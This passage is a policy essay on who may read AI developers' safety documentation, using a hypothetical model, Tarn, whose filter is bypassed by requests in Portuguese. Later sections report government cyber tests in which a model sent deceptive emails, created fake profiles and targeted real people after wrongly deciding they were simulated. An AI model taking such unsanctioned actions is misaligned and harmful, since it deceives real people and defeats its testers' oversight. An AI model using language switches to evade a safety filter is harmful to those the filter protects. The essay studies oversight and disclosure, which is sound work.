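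Specialists with access can't always pass on what they learn. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 forum post by someone who had just spent months on a project to inform the public about AI risk, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance each piece of information they want to share. If the documents were public from the start, evaluators could spend the time this takes studying the risks.

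Outside readers could also address the concern that publication puts the company that tests most carefully at a disadvantage. If every developer had to publish the languages in which it had tested its filter, a journalist with no technical training could compare Norvane's list with a competitor's and see which languages the competitor had left out.

The reply is much weaker against the worry about attackers, who can hire specialists too. Busuioc and colleagues cite Rudin's argument that people can't do much harm by "gaming" a well-designed system. Someone who pays off debts to raise a credit score, for example, does become a better borrower. But someone who learns to send Tarn dangerous requests in Portuguese only gets past the filter, so the argument is no reason for Norvane to publish that result before fixing the problem.

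## The case for graded access

A single rule for a whole document must treat its harmless parts, such as Norvane's approval procedure, like its dangerous ones, such as the requests that got past Tarn's filter. Supporters of graded access therefore think there are options between disclosure to authorities alone and disclosure to everyone. They would set access to each part of a document according to who could make good use of it and how much harm those readers could do.

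*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) uses other legal scholars' term for this, "targeted transparency", and cites the AI Act as an example because it gives authorities, downstream companies and the public different information about general-purpose models. But those grades are coarse, and the Lisbon researcher who wants Tarn's results by language gets only what the public gets. Other designs would give people like her more information. They differ in who decides on access, what each reader sees and what a reader may publish.

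### Trusted readers who keep the secrets

In 2010 the American law professor Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency" for internet companies. Trusted expert bodies would inspect everything, including trade secrets, and be legally required to keep it confidential. Outsiders can usually get such access only through a lawsuit, and Pasquale wanted regulators to have it without one.

Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, writes that for graded access to work, readers need technical knowledge, an understanding of how a system affects society, and independence from outside pressure. Someone must also be able to impose penalties for what they find. Pasquale's example of outside pressure is the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of whether Google had favoured its own services in search results. The agency recommended a lawsuit, then closed the case with a short statement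 that gave no detailed grounds. Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the recommendation, but the inquiry was confidential, so the public could not tell whether he was right.

Söderlund argues that the AI Act puts qualified transparency into law. For a high-risk system, such as the hiring tool built on Tarn, the national market surveillance authority decides when to inspect the full documentation and the training and test data. It can also demand the source code if it still cannot tell whether the system complies. A notified body sees largely the same documents but not the source code. An early draft would have given notified bodies the code too, and Söderlund suggests that lawmakers removed this access because companies feared leaks. The AI Office does the same job for general-purpose models, sometimes with help from a panel of independent scientists. Article 78 bars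 everyone with this access from publishing a company's secrets.

On this interpretation, qualified transparency is hard to distinguish from authority-only access, since every reader is an authority or works under one. Some scholars Söderlund cites would go further. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, for example, have suggested that campaign groups could review machine learning systems. The Lisbon researcher might then read Norvane's results as a member of such a group, but she still could not publish them.

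### A ruling on every claim of secrecy

Margoni and King argue that a company should never have the final say on what counts as secret. Under their proposal, if Norvane wanted to withhold a passage, it would send it to the AI Office or a national authority, with a declaration explaining why the passage met the legal definition of a trade secret and why secrecy was necessary. The authority would give a reasoned decision, which could be challenged in court. Even if Norvane won, it would have to publish a general description that outsiders could understand. The authorities would also keep a public register of anonymised rulings, to discourage companies from claiming too much.

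Under the proposal, the public summary of training content would list the main public datasets, the web domains, and the languages and dates covered, and give figures on how well the company had respected copyright holders' opt-outs. The company would give the exact make-up of private datasets to the authority, and vetted parties might inspect it in a secure computing environment. Margoni and King doubt that many training datasets are trade secrets, because companies collect so much of the material from publicly accessible sources. They think a company's method for choosing the data is more likely to qualify, and the public summary would not reveal it.

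This goes further than the Commission's existing power to rule on secrecy claims, which applies only in cases that may lead to fines. But it helps only where the law already requires publication, and the AI Act does not require companies to publish test results. If the AI Office ruled that the 68% figure was not a trade secret, Norvane could still keep it private. The authority would also need a separate standard for passages that are dangerous but have no commercial value.

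### A credit score in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused her because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that anything beyond what it had already told her was a protected trade secret.

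An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then found that the company had disclosed enough, although it had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. The information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, which did not match the decision about her.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, and the value the company had given her on each factor. It also included a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own. Some of this might be a trade secret, and the scores might be other people's personal data. The Vienna court therefore asked the EU's highest court how to proceed.

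The Court of Justice of the European Union held that data protection law gives CK a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not, because she could not understand it. If the company believes that the information contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' rights and decides how much CK may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian law that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk, because the rights must be weighed case by case.

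A judge can therefore read everything, while CK reads an explanation and whatever else the judge allows. Margoni and King argue that the same reasoning should apply to the AI Act. They point out that the Court reasoned similarly about public contracts in *Antea Polska* (C-54/21). It held that an authority may not simply accept a bidder's claim of secrecy and must, where possible, disclose the essential content of secret material in neutral form.

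The right in CK's case is much narrower than a right to read technical documentation. It belongs to people about whom a company has made a significant automated decision. An applicant rejected by the hiring tool without human involvement could use it, but the Lisbon researcher could not. Enforcement was also slow. The EU judgment came more than five years after CK first won in court, and the Vienna court still had to decide what she would see.

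### A campaign group at the table

In their article *Tripartism* (1991), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite propose giving a public interest group the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with companies, and the power to take a company to court if the regulator will not.

The article starts from the dilemma that regulators and companies often do better when they cooperate, but the closeness this requires also makes it easier for companies to capture their regulators. Moving officials to new posts every few years makes capture harder, but it also breaks up useful working relationships. A watchful third party might prevent capture without ending the cooperation.

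For example, suppose Norvane and its regulator each score 3 if Norvane complies honestly and the regulator is flexible, and 1 if Norvane evades the rules and the regulator is strict. If Norvane evades the rules and the regulator is flexible, Norvane scores 5 and the regulator 0. If Norvane complies honestly and the regulator is strict, Norvane scores 0 and the regulator 5. A regulator that cares only about its own score is always strict, which gives Norvane little reason to be honest.

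Now suppose the regulator is partly captured and cares equally about both scores, so it averages them. If Norvane is honest, the regulator prefers flexibility (3) to strictness (2.5), which is good for everyone. But it also prefers flexibility when Norvane cheats (2.5 against 1). If a campaign group can read the file, and its public criticism takes 2 points off the regulator's score for tolerating a cheat, that score falls to 0.5, below the 1 it gets from strictness. The regulator then punishes cheating and stays flexible with honest companies. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite conclude, to their own surprise, that some capture is desirable.

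In this example, the group has influence because it can complain. A law that gave it Norvane's file but barred it from publishing anything would need to leave it another way to apply pressure, such as going to court.

### Different facts for different readers

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, divide information by subject:

- Details of how a company develops and uses its models, including architecture, training data, computing power and planned products, go only to governments.
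- Information about risks, including test results, incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities, goes to governments, other developers in the scheme and independent experts.
- Information about protections, such as safeguards, monitoring and internal approval procedures, goes to the same three groups.

A developer receives reports only if it contributes its own. If Norvane's competitors contributed, they would learn about a new way of getting past filters, which might help them fix their own filters, but they would not learn how Norvane trained Tarn. Reports to competitors and experts could leave out the company's name to protect its reputation. Governments would get the name if they could show that they keep information secure. Reports could also go to different agencies by subject, with those on biological risks going to biosecurity specialists.

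The experts read the reports and advise governments on what to ask for. The scheme could be voluntary, perhaps with each company paying a deposit and getting it back in stages for reporting in good faith. If it were compulsory, the law could protect companies from liability arising from what they reported. Kolt and colleagues do not include the public among the recipients or say what the experts may publish, but they do require the experts to keep information very secure.

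### One page of Tarn's risk report

The table applies these categories to eight lines from a page of Norvane's report. "Unnamed" means the reader might get the line without Norvane's name.

| Line on the page | Governments | Other developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn has 400 billion parameters. | Yes | No | No |
| Norvane will offer Tarn to Brazilian hospitals in March. | Yes | No | No |
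| Only 2% of the filter's training examples were in Portuguese. | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| The filter stopped 98% of dangerous requests in English and 68% in Portuguese. | Yes | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| These are the 32 Portuguese requests that got through. | Yes | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| One user got past the filter forty times before anyone noticed. | Yes | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Staff monitor accounts for suspicious use. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
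| Two senior managers approved the release after hearing from the safety team. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the scheme accepted the Lisbon researcher as an expert, she would get her answer from the fourth line. She could probably also work out which company the line came from by sending Portuguese requests to a few leading models. Kolt and colleagues admit that hiding a developer's identity can be difficult.

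Only the third line explains the fault, and it is unclear who should get it. It would go only to governments if it were classed as a fact about training data, but to everyone in the scheme if it were classed as a fact about a safeguard. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and offer no precise rule for separating them. If Norvane decided, it would have an obvious reason to choose the smaller audience. An authority that ruled on each claim, as Margoni and King propose, could settle the question.

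The fifth line is more worrying because Kolt and colleagues want reports of safety tests to include the underlying data. Competitors and experts, who aren't allowed to see the number of parameters, would therefore receive the successful attacks. This protects Norvane's business better than it protects the public. A safer version would send those 32 requests only to a government testing body, at least until Norvane fixed the filter.

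The public sees none of the page, although the last line wouldn't help anyone attack Tarn. Extending Margoni and King's presumption in favour of disclosure to risk reports would fix this. Norvane would publish the approval procedure at once and the 68% figure after the repair, unless it could persuade the authority otherwise.

### More readers, more leaks

Supporters of authority-only access object that every added reader could leak the documents. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, ten readers have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and a hundred readers about 63%. Kolt and colleagues accept that attackers might intercept reports and that the intended readers might misuse them.

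Graded access can limit the damage from disclosure, because a hundred people could read the approval procedure while only ten see the test results. Margoni and King suggest borrowing "confidentiality clubs" from trade secret lawsuits, in which named people see sensitive material on strict terms. A secure reading room would make it hard to copy a large private dataset.

These precautions do much less for Tarn's weakness, which a reader could pass on in the single word "Portuguese". Delaying wider access is better protection for a secret that short. A small group could read the result first, and more people once Norvane had repaired the filter. The delay would need a time limit, because otherwise Norvane could keep the result secret by never finishing the repair.

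Grading also takes work, because officials would have to sort documents, approve readers and rule on disputes. Söderlund points out that many of the national authorities enforcing EU data protection law have lacked money, and Margoni and King warn that a staff shortage could delay disclosure. A register of past rulings would save some effort, since officials could reuse earlier decisions. Even so, an authority that could barely keep up with reading the files it already had would probably grade access badly.

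### Readers who are silenced or too agreeable

People who favour public disclosure worry that graded access would let a company appear to be under outside scrutiny while avoiding the inconvenience. If the Lisbon researcher reads the 68% figure after signing a promise to publish nothing, she cannot warn the Brazilian hospitals, but Norvane can truthfully tell them that an independent expert has examined its tests. She would have been freer to warn them if she had found the weakness herself with a paid account.

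This is a good reason to reject a complete gag, but readers could be allowed to publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. The approach in *Antea Polska* suggests how. The researcher might write that Tarn's filter is much weaker for some users than its system card implies, without naming the language. The hospitals would then know to ask questions or add their own filter. If Norvane objected, the authority could have two weeks to forbid particular sentences in writing, after which she could publish anything it had not forbidden. An attacker would learn something from her warning, though much less than from the full results.

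The choice of readers is harder to get right. An authority that wants to avoid controversy may approve researchers who rarely criticise it, and researchers who want access to next year's file have a reason to soften their criticism of this year's. Kolt and colleagues list independence among the qualities a government body needs, and for experts they list specialist knowledge, good security and a talent for spotting weaknesses. They call the experts independent but do not say who would choose them or how to keep them independent.

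Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two ways to take the choice of groups away from officials. Political parties could say in their election programmes which groups they would admit, or every citizen could get a voucher to give to a group, and the state would admit the groups that collected the most. Either method would make it harder for a regulator to choose groups friendly to it. But popular groups may not be good at reading safety cases, so for AI documents the authority would probably still have to check applicants' expertise.

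They also argue that a group can have influence without attending every meeting, as long as it has the option to attend. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a place but asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body usually warned the federation about issues that affected consumers, since it expected the federation to find out anyway and cause trouble. An AI regulator might behave similarly if several groups had the right to read its files, even if most of them rarely did so.

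Critics doubt that this is enough. When the US Environmental Protection Agency brought companies and campaigners together to negotiate rules, some scholars criticised the talks as a "closed shop". *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ayres and Braithwaite developed the idea further, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Anyone who raises an alarm, including a campaign group, may have their own interests.

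That criticism applies to any small set of approved readers, including officials. But a regulator and a campaign group probably have different loyalties, so Norvane would find it harder to win over both than the regulator alone. Much of that advantage would disappear if the regulator chose the group or could remove it for complaining.

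## Whether authorities find the faults on their own

If only the authority can read the documentation, nobody else outside the company can catch what it misses. The authority can fail in three ways. The AI Office might read Norvane's file without noticing how weak Tarn's filter is in Portuguese. It might notice and do nothing for a year. Or it might get Norvane to start a repair without warning the Brazilian hospitals that are still using Tarn.

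More readers are an obvious remedy for the first failure. They help with the second only if publicity makes the office act. Fixing the third requires a warning to the hospitals, which could be one paragraph long.

### Staff, money and the pace of releases

The UK has the best-resourced testers. The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a year and has priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. DSIT (2026), the government department then responsible for the institute, said in its annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

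That is about one model a month since the institute opened in November 2023. On 22 September 2026 alone, OpenAI and Anthropic launched three: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute can respond to such a rush by testing each model less, but it has warned that lower-budget tests can make a model look less capable of hacking than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

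CAISI, the US testing body, has much less money of its own. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports that Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand it, along with $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its leadership has been less steady. In spring 2026 the administration dismissed a new director, Collin Burns, within days of the appointment and chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead.

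The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but its staff do more than supervise models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and their work also includes promoting European AI. The Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help the office assess dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

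If thirty providers each released four models a year, and the AI Office had thirty people who could judge a technical file, each file could get about three months of one specialist's time. That is plenty of time to read the file and notice that Norvane reported no results by language, but not much for repeating the tests. The office would also need people for incidents, complaints and court cases.

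Timing may be a bigger problem than the number of faults authorities find. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers can submit a Model Report on the day of release or even later. Even if the AI Office read the report quickly, it would find many faults only after customers had started using the model. UK and US government testers often see models earlier, but only because developers agree to it.

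### An authority that tests by invitation

The UK institute has no legal power to obtain a model, which worried members of Parliament early on. Computer Weekly described a committee's concern about reports that developers were not giving the institute the access they had promised at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The government later said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It had not done so by September 2026, when the voluntary arrangement faltered.

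Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that people in Britain feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official gave the reason that "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

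Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to the three models launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed the reports. Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

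The episode still shows the risk of relying on goodwill. In July DSIT had reported that the institute had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". Those agreements did not hold when another government made a request, and the UK had no legal remedy. A month's delay also matters when the purpose is to find faults before release.

Dependence on developers could affect how candid an authority is. In August the institute reported publicly that Mythos 5 had targeted real people. None of the September reports suggest that Anthropic withheld its next model in retaliation, and the White House request is enough to explain the decision. But an institute that needs a company's permission to test future models has a reason to soften its published findings.

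In November a committee of MPs listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The institute could therefore discover that Tarn's filter was dangerously weak and be unable to stop the release.

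Legislation may fill part of this gap. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government proposed a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Enforcing the clause would be harder than drafting it, because most leading developers are in the United States or China. If Britain ordered a company to hand over a model and the United States ordered it not to, the company would have to disobey one of them. Britain could threaten to keep the model out of its market, but that might not persuade a company with most of its customers elsewhere.

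### What the testers have found

Government testers find real faults when they do get access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. British and American testers also found weaknesses in safety classifiers, which Anthropic and OpenAI then repaired.

The UK institute publishes some of its measurements too. In May 2026 it reported on tests of a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two simulated corporate networks. Shah (2026) described the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The model broke through the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. No model had broken through the second before.

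The institute's most revealing publications are about the test described earlier, in which Mythos 5 targeted real people. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran 122 hacking exercises with seven models. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, about 8%, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included deceptive emails and the fake profiles.

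The institute was partly to blame. It had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the filters that block hacking, and it had not told the models to stay offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with the company's three incidents, in which a contractor had connected the models by mistake. The institute published an incident report on 4 August, a week after the last run. It also worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, to remove what the models had left behind and notify the people the models had contacted.

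On 23 October it published a fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

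AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that the institute has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

This is good evidence that a capable authority can find a serious fault, investigate it and make it public, even when doing so embarrasses both the developer and the authority. It is weaker evidence for giving only authorities access to documents, because the institute learned of the problem by running the models, and Anthropic's files might not have revealed it. The institute was also free to publish, whereas Article 78 restricts what the AI Office can disclose.

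The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, so its record is too short to judge. Its best-known inquiries are into the summer's hacking incidents, which other people had already disclosed.

A second reader can help estimate how many faults an authority misses, which a list of discoveries also cannot show. Suppose the AI Office finds 12 faults in a set of files, an independent team finds 10 in the same files, and 6 are on both lists. The office found 6 of the team's 10, so it probably finds about 60% of all faults. That implies the files contain about 20 faults (12 ÷ 0.6), and the two groups together found 16 of them.

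If both groups look in the same places, they will overlap more and miss the same faults, which makes the estimate too favorable. Even a rough figure would be useful, though. Nobody can calculate one if the AI Office is the only reader, but it doesn't require publication, since CAISI or a few vetted researchers could be the second group.

### Tamiflu: a conclusion that did not travel

In one case from medicine, outsiders eventually read documents that a regulator already had. Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. The UK alone spent £424 million on it. Much of the evidence for that belief came from a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche-funded trials, only two of which had been published in full in scientific journals.

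In 2009, researchers working for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, tried to check the claim but could not. They asked for the clinical study reports, which are the full records of each trial and can run to thousands of pages. They got parts of some reports from the European Medicines Agency in 2011 and complete reports from Roche in 2013.

In their 2014 review, the team found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. They found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that the drug prevented serious complications. It caused more nausea and vomiting than a placebo, and more psychiatric symptoms among people who took it to prevent influenza.

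The US Food and Drug Administration had doubted for more than a decade that Tamiflu reduced complications. The American label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent bacterial complications, and in 2000 the agency told Roche to stop making misleading claims about them. So the agency had seen the problem and acted within its own field. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, another part of the same government, kept telling doctors that the drug could reduce complications, and the European regulator allowed a label that described fewer chest infections.

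The main failure was therefore in communication. Anybody could read the American label, but its single cautious sentence had less influence than a journal article with favourable numbers, and the agency made no special effort to correct other officials. The full reports gave the Cochrane team enough detail to challenge the article.

Disagreement continued after researchers gained access, but both sides could now argue about the same trials. In a 2015 reanalysis supported by a Roche grant, Dobson and colleagues looked only at patients with confirmed influenza and found fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest infections needing antibiotics.

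This case applies well to test results because Norvane, like Roche, runs the tests, writes the summary and has a favourable number to quote. If the AI Office knew about the 68% figure and made Norvane add that performance "varies by language", hospitals might still rely on the 95%. The case is a poor guide to how quickly researchers need the records. Tamiflu was the same drug in 2014 as in 2009, so a five-year struggle for the records still produced a useful answer. Norvane will have replaced Tarn long before five years pass, so researchers would need its records within weeks.

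### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open warnings

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had been recording its weaknesses for more than a year. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

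In late 2021 examiners found serious flaws in the bank's plans for raising cash in an emergency. In 2022 they downgraded its management and criticised the way it measured its exposure to rising interest rates. That summer they began working on an agreement that would have pressed the bank to fix the problems, but they had not issued it when the bank collapsed.

The review found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was. Their larger failure was that they were slow to act on the problems they did find. Examiners found problem after problem, but they gave the bank more time and gathered more evidence while it kept growing.

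US law keeps bank examiners' findings confidential, largely because a bad rating could start a run. Letting more people read them might not have helped in the case of Silicon Valley Bank, because its most important weakness was already in its public accounts. At the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion in unrecognised losses on bonds that it planned to hold until they matured, against equity of about $16 billion. Some investors and journalists noticed, but the bank and its supervisors still did not move fast enough. When depositors finally reacted, their withdrawals brought the bank down in two days.

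The supervisors' hesitation could easily recur in AI. An official who has read Norvane's file might ask the company to fix a fault, accept its promise to do so, ask again three months later and then start drafting a formal decision. Meanwhile, Norvane would keep releasing new products, and nobody would have seen any harm yet. Ten more readers of the file would only confirm what the official already knew.

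The reason for secrecy in banking applies less well here. News of an unresolved warning could lose Norvane some customers, but it couldn't ruin a sound company overnight, as a run can ruin a bank. The danger is that attackers would learn where the weakness is. An authority could avoid this by publishing only how many warnings each developer has left unresolved and for how long. An entry such as "Norvane: three warnings, the oldest open for nine months" would embarrass both the company and the authority without revealing that the weakness involves Portuguese. If the problem is a failure to act on warnings, this might do more good than publishing the file.

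### The Boeing 737 MAX: an outdated document

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the maximum movement at 0.6 degrees. Boeing later increased the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA staff knew about the change, but engineers who relied on the analysis did not. A fault in a single sensor could also activate the software.

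A 2020 report by the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA either.

Airline pilots knew even less. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Officials agreed, believing the software would operate only in conditions airline pilots would rarely encounter.

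On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to handle a tail that moved on its own, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS a few days later, but the aircraft stayed in service. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157.

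All three failures occurred here, and wider access to the FAA's files would have helped with some more than others. Outside engineers who read the safety analysis would have found the same outdated figure of 0.6 degrees, although some might have questioned the reliance on one sensor. A duty on Boeing to update the document, or a test of the finished aircraft, would have corrected the figure. If the FAA had published the December estimate at once, however, airlines and passengers would have had a strong reason to refuse to fly, and the agency would have found it very hard to wait.

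Boeing could have given pilots the manual page they needed without publishing anything else. That would not have fully solved the problem, since the Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA and Boeing had issued guidance and still could not save the aircraft.

The outdated analysis is the part of the Boeing case that applies most directly to AI. AI developers adjust their models until release and often afterwards, so Norvane's test results could be just as out of date, whoever reads them. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification on its behalf, and the AI Act similarly lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Like the pilots, the hospitals that build on Tarn are responsible for using a product whose maker decides what the instructions include.

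Harm from an AI system can be harder to trace to its cause than an airliner crash. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and usually learn why it happened. If somebody used Tarn's help to make a weapon, investigators might never connect the attack to a conversation in Portuguese. A fault that the authority missed before release could therefore stay hidden much longer than the MCAS fault did.

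### How much more readers would change

In the earlier example, the AI Office had a 60% chance of spotting a fault, rising to 76% if ten outsiders also read the file. A fault still has to be repaired after someone spots it, so suppose the office secures a timely repair for half of the faults that anyone finds.

| Who reads the file | Share of found faults repaired in time | Share of all faults repaired in time |
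|---|---|---|
| The office alone | 50% | 30% |
| The office and ten outsiders | 50% | 38% |
| The office alone, with a legal deadline for repairs | 80% | 48% |
| The office and ten outsiders, with the deadline | 80% | 61% |

With these numbers, a deadline gets more faults repaired than ten extra outside readers do. The readers would help more than the deadline if the office were quick to act but poor at noticing faults. An office that found only 20% of faults and had 80% of those repaired would get 16% of all faults repaired on its own. Adding the ten readers would raise the share found to about 52% and the share of all faults repaired to about 42%.

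It is still uncertain which kind of authority is more common in AI. The UK institute notices faults and discloses at least some of them quickly, but it cannot order a repair. The AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, though it has yet to show how well it reviews what it receives. Legal powers would probably help the UK institute more than additional readers of its files would. Outside readers could add more at the AI Office, which already has legal powers.

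## Whether an authority can be trusted as the only reader: the US federal review of 2026

If only one authority can read developers' files, it could find every fault and still misuse its position. Officials could favour one company, be lenient with another or change their rules halfway through a review, and nobody outside could tell. In 2026 the US government began reviewing frontier models before release under rules it refused to publish. The case is a test of how an authority behaves when it can decide for itself how open to be.

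The secrets here are mainly the rules of the review and the names of the organisations that got early access to new models, not developers' technical documents. The case can therefore show whether officials will explain how they use their power, but not whether anyone would be safer if the public could read Norvane's test results.

### What Executive Order 14409 classified

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a later lawsuit, section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The process would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model was covered and, if so, give officials up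 to 30 days of access before release. Selected "trusted partners" could also get early access.

The threshold is classified too. Developers and researchers learn it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides when sharing it is appropriate. But the order did not classify the framework, and policymakers expected to see it.

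If Norvane were planning a new version of Tarn, it might not know what hacking score would trigger a review. But the order did not stop the government from publishing what the review would involve, how long it could last and who else would get early access to Tarn.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as giving the government an "early look" at certain powerful models, to make it more aware of possible security risks.

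### CAISI stops publishing

Until that month, outsiders could read some of the government's own findings. CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, had published evaluations in September 2025 and May 2026 that reported serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The many June reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop go back to one Wall Street Journal article, published by Amrith Ramkumar on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and describes the instruction as a pause while officials implemented the executive order. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, refers to several people familiar with the matter and describes an instruction to stop, without mentioning a pause.

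Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the reports by writing to two White House officials. In the *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), dated 26 June, he cites the Journal's article and asks them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

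Better evidence came in November, when the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), adds that a White House office had begun informally supervising the centre's staff. The pause had lasted five months, whatever officials intended in June.

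The centre had become less open before the order. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

This weakens one of the better defences of authority-only access, which is that an authority can publish its own conclusions without publishing Norvane's files, as the UK institute did after the Mythos 5 incident. CAISI used to publish its conclusions too, but no law required it to, and the administration could end the practice with an instruction.

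### Ninety minutes for Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company suspended access to both models worldwide within ninety minutes. The bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had ever used to restrict access to an AI model.

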